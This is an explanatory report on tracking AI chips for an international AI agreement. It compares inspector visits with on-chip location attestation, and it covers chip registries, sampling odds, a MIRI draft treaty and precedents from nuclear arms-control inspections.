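# Tracking AI chips under an international agreement: physical inspection and on-chip location mechanisms

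## What has to be located, and the two ways of doing it

Tracking AI chips means establishing where the processors that train and run large AI models are, and keeping that information current as owners install, sell, move and scrap them. Governments already try to do some of this to enforce export controls, the rules on which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. Researchers have proposed also using it to check compliance with an international agreement limiting AI development. The two methods are to have inspectors visit data centres and count the chips, and to have the chips report their own location electronically.

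### Why limits on AI depend on hardware

Most proposed agreements would limit training, the long computation that produces an AI model, or deployment, which is running the finished model for users. Outsiders can see little of either. A model is a set of files that anyone can copy, and the largest openly published ones take up about one terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), so a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Hardware is easier to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for checking compute, the hardware used for AI: the most advanced models need a great deal of it, large installations are hard to overlook, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and few companies make it.

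*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments can be confident that nobody is secretly building a dangerous system if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. Locating the chips is the first step. It doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, but without it the other checks cover only the hardware that someone chose to show.

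"Nearly all" is a demanding standard because the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that roughly 20 million had shipped by late 2025. A regime that located 99% of them would still leave about 200,000 unaccounted for, which is more than the 10,000 or 100,000 chips Barnett gives as the number for training one frontier model.

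The number of chips that can acceptably go untracked also shrinks over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Distributed training adds to the problem by spreading one training run over several sites, so 20 buildings with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one building with 100,000. The proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) set different thresholds for monitoring or licensing a cluster, ranging from 16 H100s to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which is somewhere between 500 and 1,000 H100s depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

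### Chips, data centres and the registry

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many simultaneous calculations that large AI models require. Nvidia designed about half of the 20 million chips in Epoch AI's count, and those chips supply over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei designed most of the other chips. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

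The companies that design AI chips generally do not manufacture them. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory inside them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Huawei's chips, about 6% of the total in 2025, come through a separate manufacturing chain.

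Once sold, the chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart advise governments to follow the chips from the factory rather than rely on spotting suspicious buildings.

The public has only a rough idea of where the chips have gone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. More is known about who owns the chips. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. But an owner's data centres can be on a different continent from its headquarters, and the company using the chips often rents them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*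 explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company, but that its catalogue of identified facilities covered only 15% of the chips.

A chip registry would close that gap by recording each chip's identity, owner and declared location. Owners would have to update it when they sell or move a chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry with mandatory reporting of possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a chain of custody, from fabrication to destruction, to the records states keep of nuclear material.

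Both methods of locating chips rely on this list. An inspector who counts 8,000 chips can't tell whether the count is right without a record of how many there should be, and a chip that reports its location as Ohio is in the wrong place only if somebody declared it elsewhere. Listing new chips is relatively easy because fewer than 20 factories make them, but Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, knew of no central tracking of the millions already sold. US export records don't solve this problem because, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, they add up shipments over the years and do not show what is in a building today.

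### Two methods

In physical inspection, a country declares the data centres that hold its AI chips and enters the chips in the registry. Inspectors then visit, compare the racks with the registry and check the serial numbers of a random sample. If the parties fear that chips could be removed between visits, they can add security cameras and control the exits. They can also agree to gather their chips in fewer buildings, whoever owns them. All of this requires people, and later perhaps cameras, inside somebody else's facility.

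With an on-chip mechanism, a chip replies to messages from servers at known places, and the delay of each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. The mechanism may be part of the chip or its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), or it may sit on a second, simpler processor that technicians attach to a chip already in use. Nobody has to enter the building for each check, and the parties can choose how precise the reported location is. For example, it may show the country or region but not the address.

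A server that receives such a reply needs assurance that it came from one particular chip and not from a computer imitating it. Each chip therefore holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the checker holds a matching public key, which does not need to be secret. H100s already contain such a private key. The server sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip combines this number with its private key to compute a signature. Anybody with the public key can test the signature, but producing it requires the private key. A recording of an earlier reply would fail the test because it was computed from a different random number. A signed statement about a device's identity or state that can be checked from a distance is called remote attestation.

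The signature proves only that whoever replied has the key. If someone extracts the key from a chip, an ordinary computer in the approved data centre can answer in the chip's name while the chip itself runs in another country. The main security question for on-chip location is therefore how well the chip protects its key, and Scher and Thiergart found this unclear for existing chips.

### Three tasks

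Any method the parties choose has to confirm that declared chips are present, detect when they leave, and find undeclared chips. A method can do one of these tasks well and another badly.

To confirm presence, the checker starts with a list of chips and looks for any that are missing. Checking a small sample can be enough. If one chip in twenty is missing from a large hall and inspectors pick 60 entries at random, the chance that they find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. This assumes that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake, and serial-number stickers are easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then switching a chip on and requesting an attestation from it, so a single visit can use both methods.

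A count of chips is accurate only on the day it is made. Cameras or repeated signals from the chips can show whether any leave after that. Some chips will leave for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would discard about 450 a year. Unless someone checks what happens to the discarded chips, an owner can report a working chip as faulty and sell it.

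Finding undeclared chips is a different kind of work because they have no registered location for inspectors to check. Investigators have to draw on other evidence, such as sales records, customs data, informants, electricity use and satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably pick out a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth that size looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. After allowing for owners whom researchers could probably identify with more effort, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for. They expect finding undeclared chips to become unmanageable before any other task as the relevant cluster size falls.

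That conclusion is weaker if the parties follow every new chip from the factory, because they then need to search only for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. Those older chips still matter, because someone could add unregistered ones to a training run on registered chips and push it over a limit unnoticed.

### Two opponents

How well a check must work depends on who is trying to beat it. A smuggler diverts chips for money, moving them from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling is discovered.

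Smugglers can be inventive. In a 2026 US indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to send chips to China and set out dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. But profit limits what a smuggler will spend on deception. In one case in Epoch AI's list, chips worth about $50 million resold for $103 million. A check that costs more than that margin to defeat would make the smuggling unprofitable, so Avellar and Grunewald count a mechanism as useful even when a determined opponent could evade it.

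A state that wants to cheat on a treaty has no such margin to protect. Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is one of the world's most capable states, with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on subverting the checks. Such a state could plant a weakness in a chip during manufacture or power a hidden cluster from a naval reactor. Barnett adds that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or keep them in military data centres and refuse to discuss them.

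The host government's role also changes, because a government that may help inspectors against a smuggler is itself the party under suspicion in a treaty. Even an honest government must find a way to show a rival that its territory holds no significant untracked hardware, including hardware smuggled in without its knowledge and absent from official records.

Nearly all practical experience with tracking AI chips comes from export control, where the adversaries are smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald regard that work as a test bed for later agreements. It can show whether serial numbers match, how long a visit takes and what owners will tolerate, but not how a mechanism would fare against a state. Experts disagree widely on that point. Estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected for hardware-based checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total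 impossibility.

### Political will as a set of consents

Researchers on this subject often say that a measure needs "political will". Scher and Thiergart define the term as committed support from key decision-makers, and they assume a great deal of it, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. The term is too broad for comparing actual cases, since the decision-makers are different people with different things to lose. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort methods by the cooperation they require. Satellites need nobody's permission, inspections need the inspected state's permission, and location tracking on chips needs the manufacturers' permission. On this view, political will is the willingness of each party whose consent is needed to accept the burdens of the measure, and four parties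 matter most.

| Whose consent | What physical inspection asks of them | What on-chip mechanisms ask of them |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Entry for foreign inspectors, possibly to sensitive sites | Permission for chips on its territory to report to outside servers |
| Data-centre owner | Access to halls and inventory records, perhaps permanent cameras | Software updates and a network connection; for attached devices, a technician's visit |
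| Chipmaker | Production and sales records for the registry | New firmware, safe storage of keys, perhaps a new chip design |
| Rival state | Acceptance of the count as proof, and usually inspections in return | Confidence that nobody has built a secret weakness into the chip or the servers |

One party's agreement does not secure the others'. An American law can require Nvidia, but not Huawei, to redesign a chip. The owner of a commercial data centre may accept inspectors as a condition of buying more hardware while the host government refuses them entry to the country. A government may also open every commercial site but keep its military ones closed, which gives the rival state reason to withhold its own consent. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips out of sensitive military facilities for this reason.

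## The inspection scheme in two treaty proposals

Two documents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe what an inspection regime would require in practice. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects powerful AI built with current methods to kill everyone, and it wants governments to halt that work by treaty. The report by Scher and Thiergart surveys ways of verifying compliance with such a treaty. A year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with deadlines, numbers and an inspecting body in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

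Both documents would rely on inspectors first, because Scher and Thiergart judged secure on-chip mechanisms to be at least two years away. Inspections need no new technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, they could start almost immediately but would need a tighter, more detailed agreement because governments would have to let foreigners into data centres.

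### Who must declare what, and to whom

The draft agreement applies to any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if the chips are in one place or work together over a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover almost no private individuals, but it would cover a university laboratory or start-up with three large servers.

Scher and colleagues chose this size to fit the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires approval for runs of more than 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would reach the approval threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. Ten such groups together could reach the ban threshold in about 73 days, so the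 draft also forbids owners from pooling small groups, and it bans research into training across separate sites. The draft would also stop research on more efficient algorithms, because efficiency currently triples each year, and at that rate the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips after two years.

Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every such cluster on their territory, bring it into a declared facility and hand over a register. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, how they are networked, and any serial numbers or other identifiers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within one country, would require approval and 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

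A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would receive the registers and coordinate the inspections. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee it, and either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Member states would do much of the inspecting themselves. The United States and China would also each run an independent verification effort, using their own intelligence services and everything the Technical Body collects.

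### How many chips to check

Once a government has filed its register, inspectors visit the declared facilities and look for a random sample of the listed chips. The required sample size can be calculated from the chance of detecting a missing chip. If a share f of the listed chips is missing and inspectors pick n entries at random, each entry has a 1 − f chance of matching a chip that is still there. The chance that all n chips are present is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

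If a facility declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, the missing share f is 1%, and 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. If only 100 chips are missing, f is 0.1%, and the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. In general, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by f.

The formula doesn't include the size of the facility, because each pick finds a gap with probability f whether the building holds 100,000 chips or a million. Inspectors who never check the same chip twice do slightly better than the formula predicts, especially in small facilities. With 1% of chips missing, 300 checks succeed 95% of the time among 100,000 chips and 97% of the time among 1,000.

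This holds when a fixed share of chips is missing, but the danger depends on how many are missing. If 10,000 chips are missing from a 100,000-chip facility, that is 10%, and 30 checks would probably reveal the gap. Spread over 20 million chips worldwide, the same 10,000 are only 0.05%, and finding one would take about 6,000 checks. If 1,000 were missing, it would take about 60,000. Even that is feasible, since five inspectors spending ten minutes on each check could finish in about a year, not counting travel.

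Some practical details matter more than the total. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every gap, but if the owner has filled half of the empty slots with convincing dummies, the sample has to double. Owners also tend to remove whole servers, and an H100 server usually holds eight chips. Inspectors would therefore do better to check one chip in each of 300 servers than to check all 304 chips in 38 servers. Opening only 38 servers would save time, but if the owner removed whole servers, it amounts to only 38 independent checks, and the chance of noticing that 1% of the chips are missing drops from 95% to 32%.

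A gap can result from broken chips as well as from cheating. At the fault rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an honest facility would lose about 0.11% of its chips to faults between two quarterly updates, which is as large as the gap that 3,000 checks can detect. The draft's rule on broken chips helps inspectors distinguish the two causes, because a faulty chip should still be in storage and they can ask to see it.

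Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so a sample of any size cannot reveal undeclared chips. A government with 100,000 declared chips and 50,000 hidden ones would pass the inspection if every declared chip were in place.

### Watching the chips between visits

Scher and Thiergart propose continuous monitoring wherever routine visits would be too infrequent to catch an owner moving chips out. Data centres already have security cameras, but the inspectors would probably install their own to see whether anyone removes, adds or tampers with chips. Everything entering or leaving the building would pass through a few exits that both sides watch, an arrangement borrowed from a nuclear arms treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimate that these exit controls would take less than two years to set up.

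They also suggest comparing a facility's measured power draw with what its declared chips should need. If the draw is higher, the facility may contain undeclared chips. This works poorly where old and new chips run side by side or where other computers share the building. It could also miss a small proportion of hidden chips, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and another 1,000 would raise consumption by only 1%.

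The draft agreement provides for a count of the chips and for continuous on-site checks of what they are doing at every declared cluster. If the Technical Body can't be confident that the chips are doing nothing forbidden, the owner must switch them off.

Repeating all this at thousands of sites would be expensive, which is the main argument for consolidation. Under the draft, large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned if they accept monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours. If a country still has too many sites to monitor, the Technical Body can order it to merge them.

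Owners would have to consent or lose their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips or offer subsidised electricity in the shared facilities. They also suggest that the United States could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Scher and Thiergart earlier proposed a milder version, with tax incentives for universities and small companies that place their chips in large data centres.

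Consolidation puts a country's computing power in a few places where its government could seize it, leave the agreement and start training. Scher and colleagues accept this risk of a quick "breakout". They considered destroying the chips and the factories instead, which might force a government to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they wanted to keep existing AI services running. They rely on other states to notice a breakout and respond, and they expect concentrated chips to be easier to disable.

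### Following chips rather than hunting for buildings

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments also search for secret data centres, but rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory. One reason is that distributed training can use inconspicuous sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and could be hidden among the many large data centres worldwide, about 500 of which already had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023. Concealment also gets easier as hardware becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, so after three years a site with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

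Searching for buildings would also lead inspectors to many data centres that do not run AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use, and some of the other data centres host governments' classified networks. Asking to enter those would cause disputes over sites that may contain no AI chips.

AI chips come from few factories. The draft agreement would place monitors there to follow each new chip through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a declared facility. Monitoring would also cover the specialised memory that distinguishes AI chips from the phone processors made in some of the same plants. A factory that cannot be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could normally sell chips to each other but not to other countries, which would give those countries a reason to join.

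Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China, one of the two governments in charge, does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

The proposals' preference for tracking chips rather than buildings makes sense for hardware that hasn't been made yet. But it depends on the supply chain staying narrow, and China is building its own. For Huawei's chips, the factory records would come from companies in a country whose compliance is in question, so foreign inspectors would have to be present in those factories too.

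### The chips already sold

Factory monitoring does not cover chips that have already left the factory. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the world probably had a few million high-performance AI chips. A year later, Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million.

The total has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, published in April 2026, puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies some 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held through 2026, the stock is now nearer 50 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

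These are estimates, because chip companies don't consistently publish what they sell. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end. The database also leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped. An outsider with only these figures could not tell whether a declaration was complete or left out a tenth of the chips, and a tenth of 20 million chips is enough for many frontier training runs.

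Inspectors would therefore need the companies' records. Scher and colleagues want chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors to hand over several years of sales data to their governments, and foreign inspectors to check samples of it. Authorities could then compare the number of chips sold to each buyer with the number declared and destroyed, and investigate any difference. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a channel that left a record.

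Most of the computing power should be easy to find this way, since it belongs to five large American companies. The rest includes chips that have changed hands several times and chips that their owners obtained illegally. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into China. China's authorities would have to find these chips and convince the United States that they had found them all. The draft's offers of payment and protection for whistleblowers are meant for the owners of such chips and their employees.

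Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because growth in the total doesn't reduce the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The argument would be stronger if it also allowed for ageing. AI chips typically serve for only a few years, so a hidden stock with no new supply would lose value. But that loss would be slow compared with the pace of AI progress, and a forbidden training run would need the chips for only weeks or months.

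### Finding undeclared clusters

Large hidden clusters are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues rate the methods for finding clusters of each size and propose a schedule that starts with the largest. They consider facilities with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

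| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time it would need for a banned training run | Use of satellite images to foreign inspectors | Registration in the phased schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | High | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | High | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Limited | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | None | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | None | Year 2 |

Most chips are in a few large facilities, so this order would put most of them under monitoring within days. The two years given in the last row contradicts the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Two years is more believable, given how Scher and colleagues themselves rate the search methods. During that time, nobody could be sure that a government's register was complete.

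For small clusters, the useful evidence comes from sales records, informants and police work, such as officers posing as buyers of smuggled chips. A domestic authority can gather all of this evidence, but a foreign government can't and has to judge whether the host country is searching honestly.

The draft allows challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites that no one has declared. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving it. Any member can request an inspection, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. Since the United States and China both sit on the council, each could block an inspection on its own territory. The other side could learn something from the refusal, but not whether the building contained chips. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year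 in each country unless the council changes the number, so inspectors would need good intelligence about where to look.

### Whether access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart's most hopeful claim is that access can often make up for missing technology. This is convincing for chips in a declared facility. A chip with a well-protected private key could show remotely that it was in Ohio, but an inspector can confirm this in person, and a camera can watch the chip until the next visit. The inspector still needs a way to tell a real chip from a dummy, but verification doesn't depend entirely on whether a state's engineers can extract a key.

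Inspectors' access helps much less with finding hidden chips, because they can't ask to enter a building they don't know about. On-chip mechanisms would not solve this problem for old hardware, since, as Scher and colleagues point out, an owner who wants to hide chips can decline to install the tracking software. Governments would then have to rely on intelligence work, whose success depends on skill and luck as well as political will.

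Inspectors given access may also learn things that their hosts want to keep secret. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the downsides of their proposal. Companies would worry about their models and the design of their data centres, and governments about military computing. Scher and Thiergart compare the secrecy that might one day surround AI code to the secrecy around the locations of nuclear weapons.

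They reply in part that locating chips requires little of this information. Inspectors can count chips and watch them on camera without reading any code, and keeping AI chips out of buildings with other sensitive equipment limits what else inspectors might see. Under the draft, the inspected country may also reject individual members of a challenge inspection team, and inspectors may report only what bears on the agreement. At especially sensitive installations, the Technical Body can rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

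These safeguards seem workable for commercial data centres, with one large exception: the draft requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each government would therefore receive details of networks belonging to the other country's companies. The two governments would be unlikely to accept less, since neither would trust a summary, but companies would have to rely on a rival state to keep their information confidential.

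This reply is weaker for military sites. Scher and Thiergart argue for inspectors because they judge that remote technology isn't yet secure against a state. Replacing inspectors with automated checks at the most sensitive sites would mean relying on that technology where a state has the most reason to defeat it. A government may also object to the register. Scher and colleagues value consolidation partly because it would make chips easier to disable if a country broke the agreement, and a defence ministry would see that an attacker could use a register of every large cluster to choose targets.

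### If political will is only partial

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk of extinction as MIRI does. The scheme is therefore designed for frightened governments, and governments that were only somewhat concerned might accept less of it.

In the first case, the United States and China take part but many other countries don't. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the two countries have received about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022. The remaining 18% of 20 million H100-equivalents is 3.6 million, far more than a frontier training run needs. The draft would deny new chips to countries that stay out and pressure them to join, but their existing chips would remain usable for years.

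Governments might instead agree to monitor only large data centres, which would need far fewer inspectors and still cover most chips. Scher and Thiergart think a focus on data centres could be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less determined to cheat than a state would be. Against a state, they want the checks to make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A state that hid 10,000 of its million chips would be slowed by about that factor. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, and all of them escaped monitoring, a forbidden run would take only about three times as long as with the full stock.

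Voluntary registration is politically the easiest option, but Scher and colleagues reject it as a basis for a halt. Some owners would refuse, and each government would assume that the other was holding chips back. They accept it as a first step, however. Their plan for reaching the full agreement starts with voluntary disclosures between the United States and China about large data centres, then moves to joint trials of the checks, and finally makes the checks binding.

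A government could do some of the preparation under its own law, without a foreign government's consent. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart urged governments to start tracking the resale of H100s and to make large computing providers report where their AI data centres are, with inspections to confirm the reports. Waiting for a treaty would make the first register harder to compile, since each quarter's sales add chips that owners can resell or move before anyone has recorded them.

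## What nuclear inspectors were allowed to do, and for how long

Scher and Thiergart's proposed exit controls for data centres copy an arrangement that American inspectors operated outside a Soviet missile factory from 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Governments have also let inspectors onto nuclear missile bases, under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and into civilian nuclear plants, under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA had such agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025. The INF Treaty allowed 13 years of monitoring at the factory gate, and New START inspections lasted nine years. IAEA inspections have continued for more than 50 years, with interruptions.

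### At the gates of two missile plants

The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had to destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspectors could watch the destruction. Making sure that nobody built new missiles of the banned types was harder, because the Soviet Union planned to keep producing a permitted missile, the SS-25, in the same plant at Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. One way to tell them apart was by the length of the second stage, which was 3.07 metres in the SS-25 and 2.87 metres in the SS-20.

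According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter on how the two countries carried out the treaty, negotiators agreed that up to 30 Americans could live near the plant and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years. The Americans could patrol the perimeter but could not go inside. When a railcar big enough to hold an SS-20 came out, they weighed it, measured it and scanned it to find the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and look at it with the canister open.

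These rules let the inspectors learn whether a departing missile was an SS-20, but very little else about Soviet missile production. On visits to other sites, inspectors could not take their own photographs. Their escorts took them on instant film that produced two copies, so each government knew exactly which photographs the other had.

The Soviet Union had earlier rejected inspections, in the arms talks of the early 1970s, because it feared espionage (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). In 1979, NATO responded to new Soviet missiles by agreeing to accept new American ones and to support negotiations on limiting both (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2018). By 1987, each side could get rid of missiles that threatened it by giving up its own. Soviet negotiators then proposed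 many of the sensors for Votkinsk themselves.

Access also had to be mutual. The United States had no plant that posed quite the same problem, but it opened one to inspection in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for its banned Pershing II missiles. The first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna the same day. If the Soviet Union stopped assembling lookalike missiles for a year, both teams would have to leave.

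Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START, until it expired in December 2009. By then Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force. The Congressional Research Service report *The New START Treaty* quotes an inspector who called the work "very monotonous" and said months could pass without a missile to inspect. Negotiators left gate monitoring out of New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

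The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over cheating. In 2014, 13 years after the treaty's gate-monitoring rights expired, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively credits American satellites and other remote monitoring with the discovery. Both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it lapsed that August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

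### Eighteen visits a year to missile bases

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also required something close to the chip registry in the AI proposals. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, such as a serial number, and a shared database recorded where each one was. A country had to update the database whenever it moved a missile to another facility. Inspectors could then read the identifiers at a base to confirm that the missiles there were the ones listed in the database.

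Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them "Type One" and eight "Type Two", as *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* records. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes a Type One inspection. The hosts declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base. Inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads. Soft covers hid the warheads' technical details but not their number.

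If a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in twenty, ten random checks a year would have had only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of finding any of them. Governments accepted those odds because they also watched the same bases by satellite, and a country that lied had to keep its false claims consistent across thousands of notices about missile movements. The State Department also argues that even a modest risk of being caught deters false declarations.

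The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. *New START expires*, on the Uzbek site buzb.uz, reports a total of over 300 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. The inspection total is about what one would expect, since both countries using their full quotas for nine years would come to 324.

START had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia had fewer sites by 2010 and that one New START inspection could cover what had previously taken two. American commanders had also complained that inspections disrupted their operations. Both governments still wanted some inspections to resume, because those under START had stopped in December 2009 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*).

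Negotiators also had to satisfy domestic politicians. According to the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty required the countries to share data from missile test flights partly because some senators insisted on it. Her team did not need the data to verify compliance.

### Seals, cameras and accounts

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check those reports by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories.

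The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. For plutonium that is 8 kilograms, which would fit in a half-litre bottle. Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA wants at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

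Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact, the last count still holds and they don't have to repeat it. Seals would be harder to use in a data centre. Nuclear material can sit in a sealed container for years, but technicians have to open servers to replace faulty chips, which would break the seal each time.

In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year and checked some 25,000 seals. Nuclear Engineering International reports in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites that year. Its verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, or roughly $50,000 per field visit, including laboratories and office staff. Some visits are much larger than others, such as the yearly stocktaking at a big plant, which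 can occupy ten inspectors for one to two weeks and often requires the plant to shut down.

Companies and governments worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The IAEA therefore accepts escorts for its inspectors, and its cameras do not transmit live pictures. Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules. A 1998 IAEA history, which Baker cites, reports no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970.

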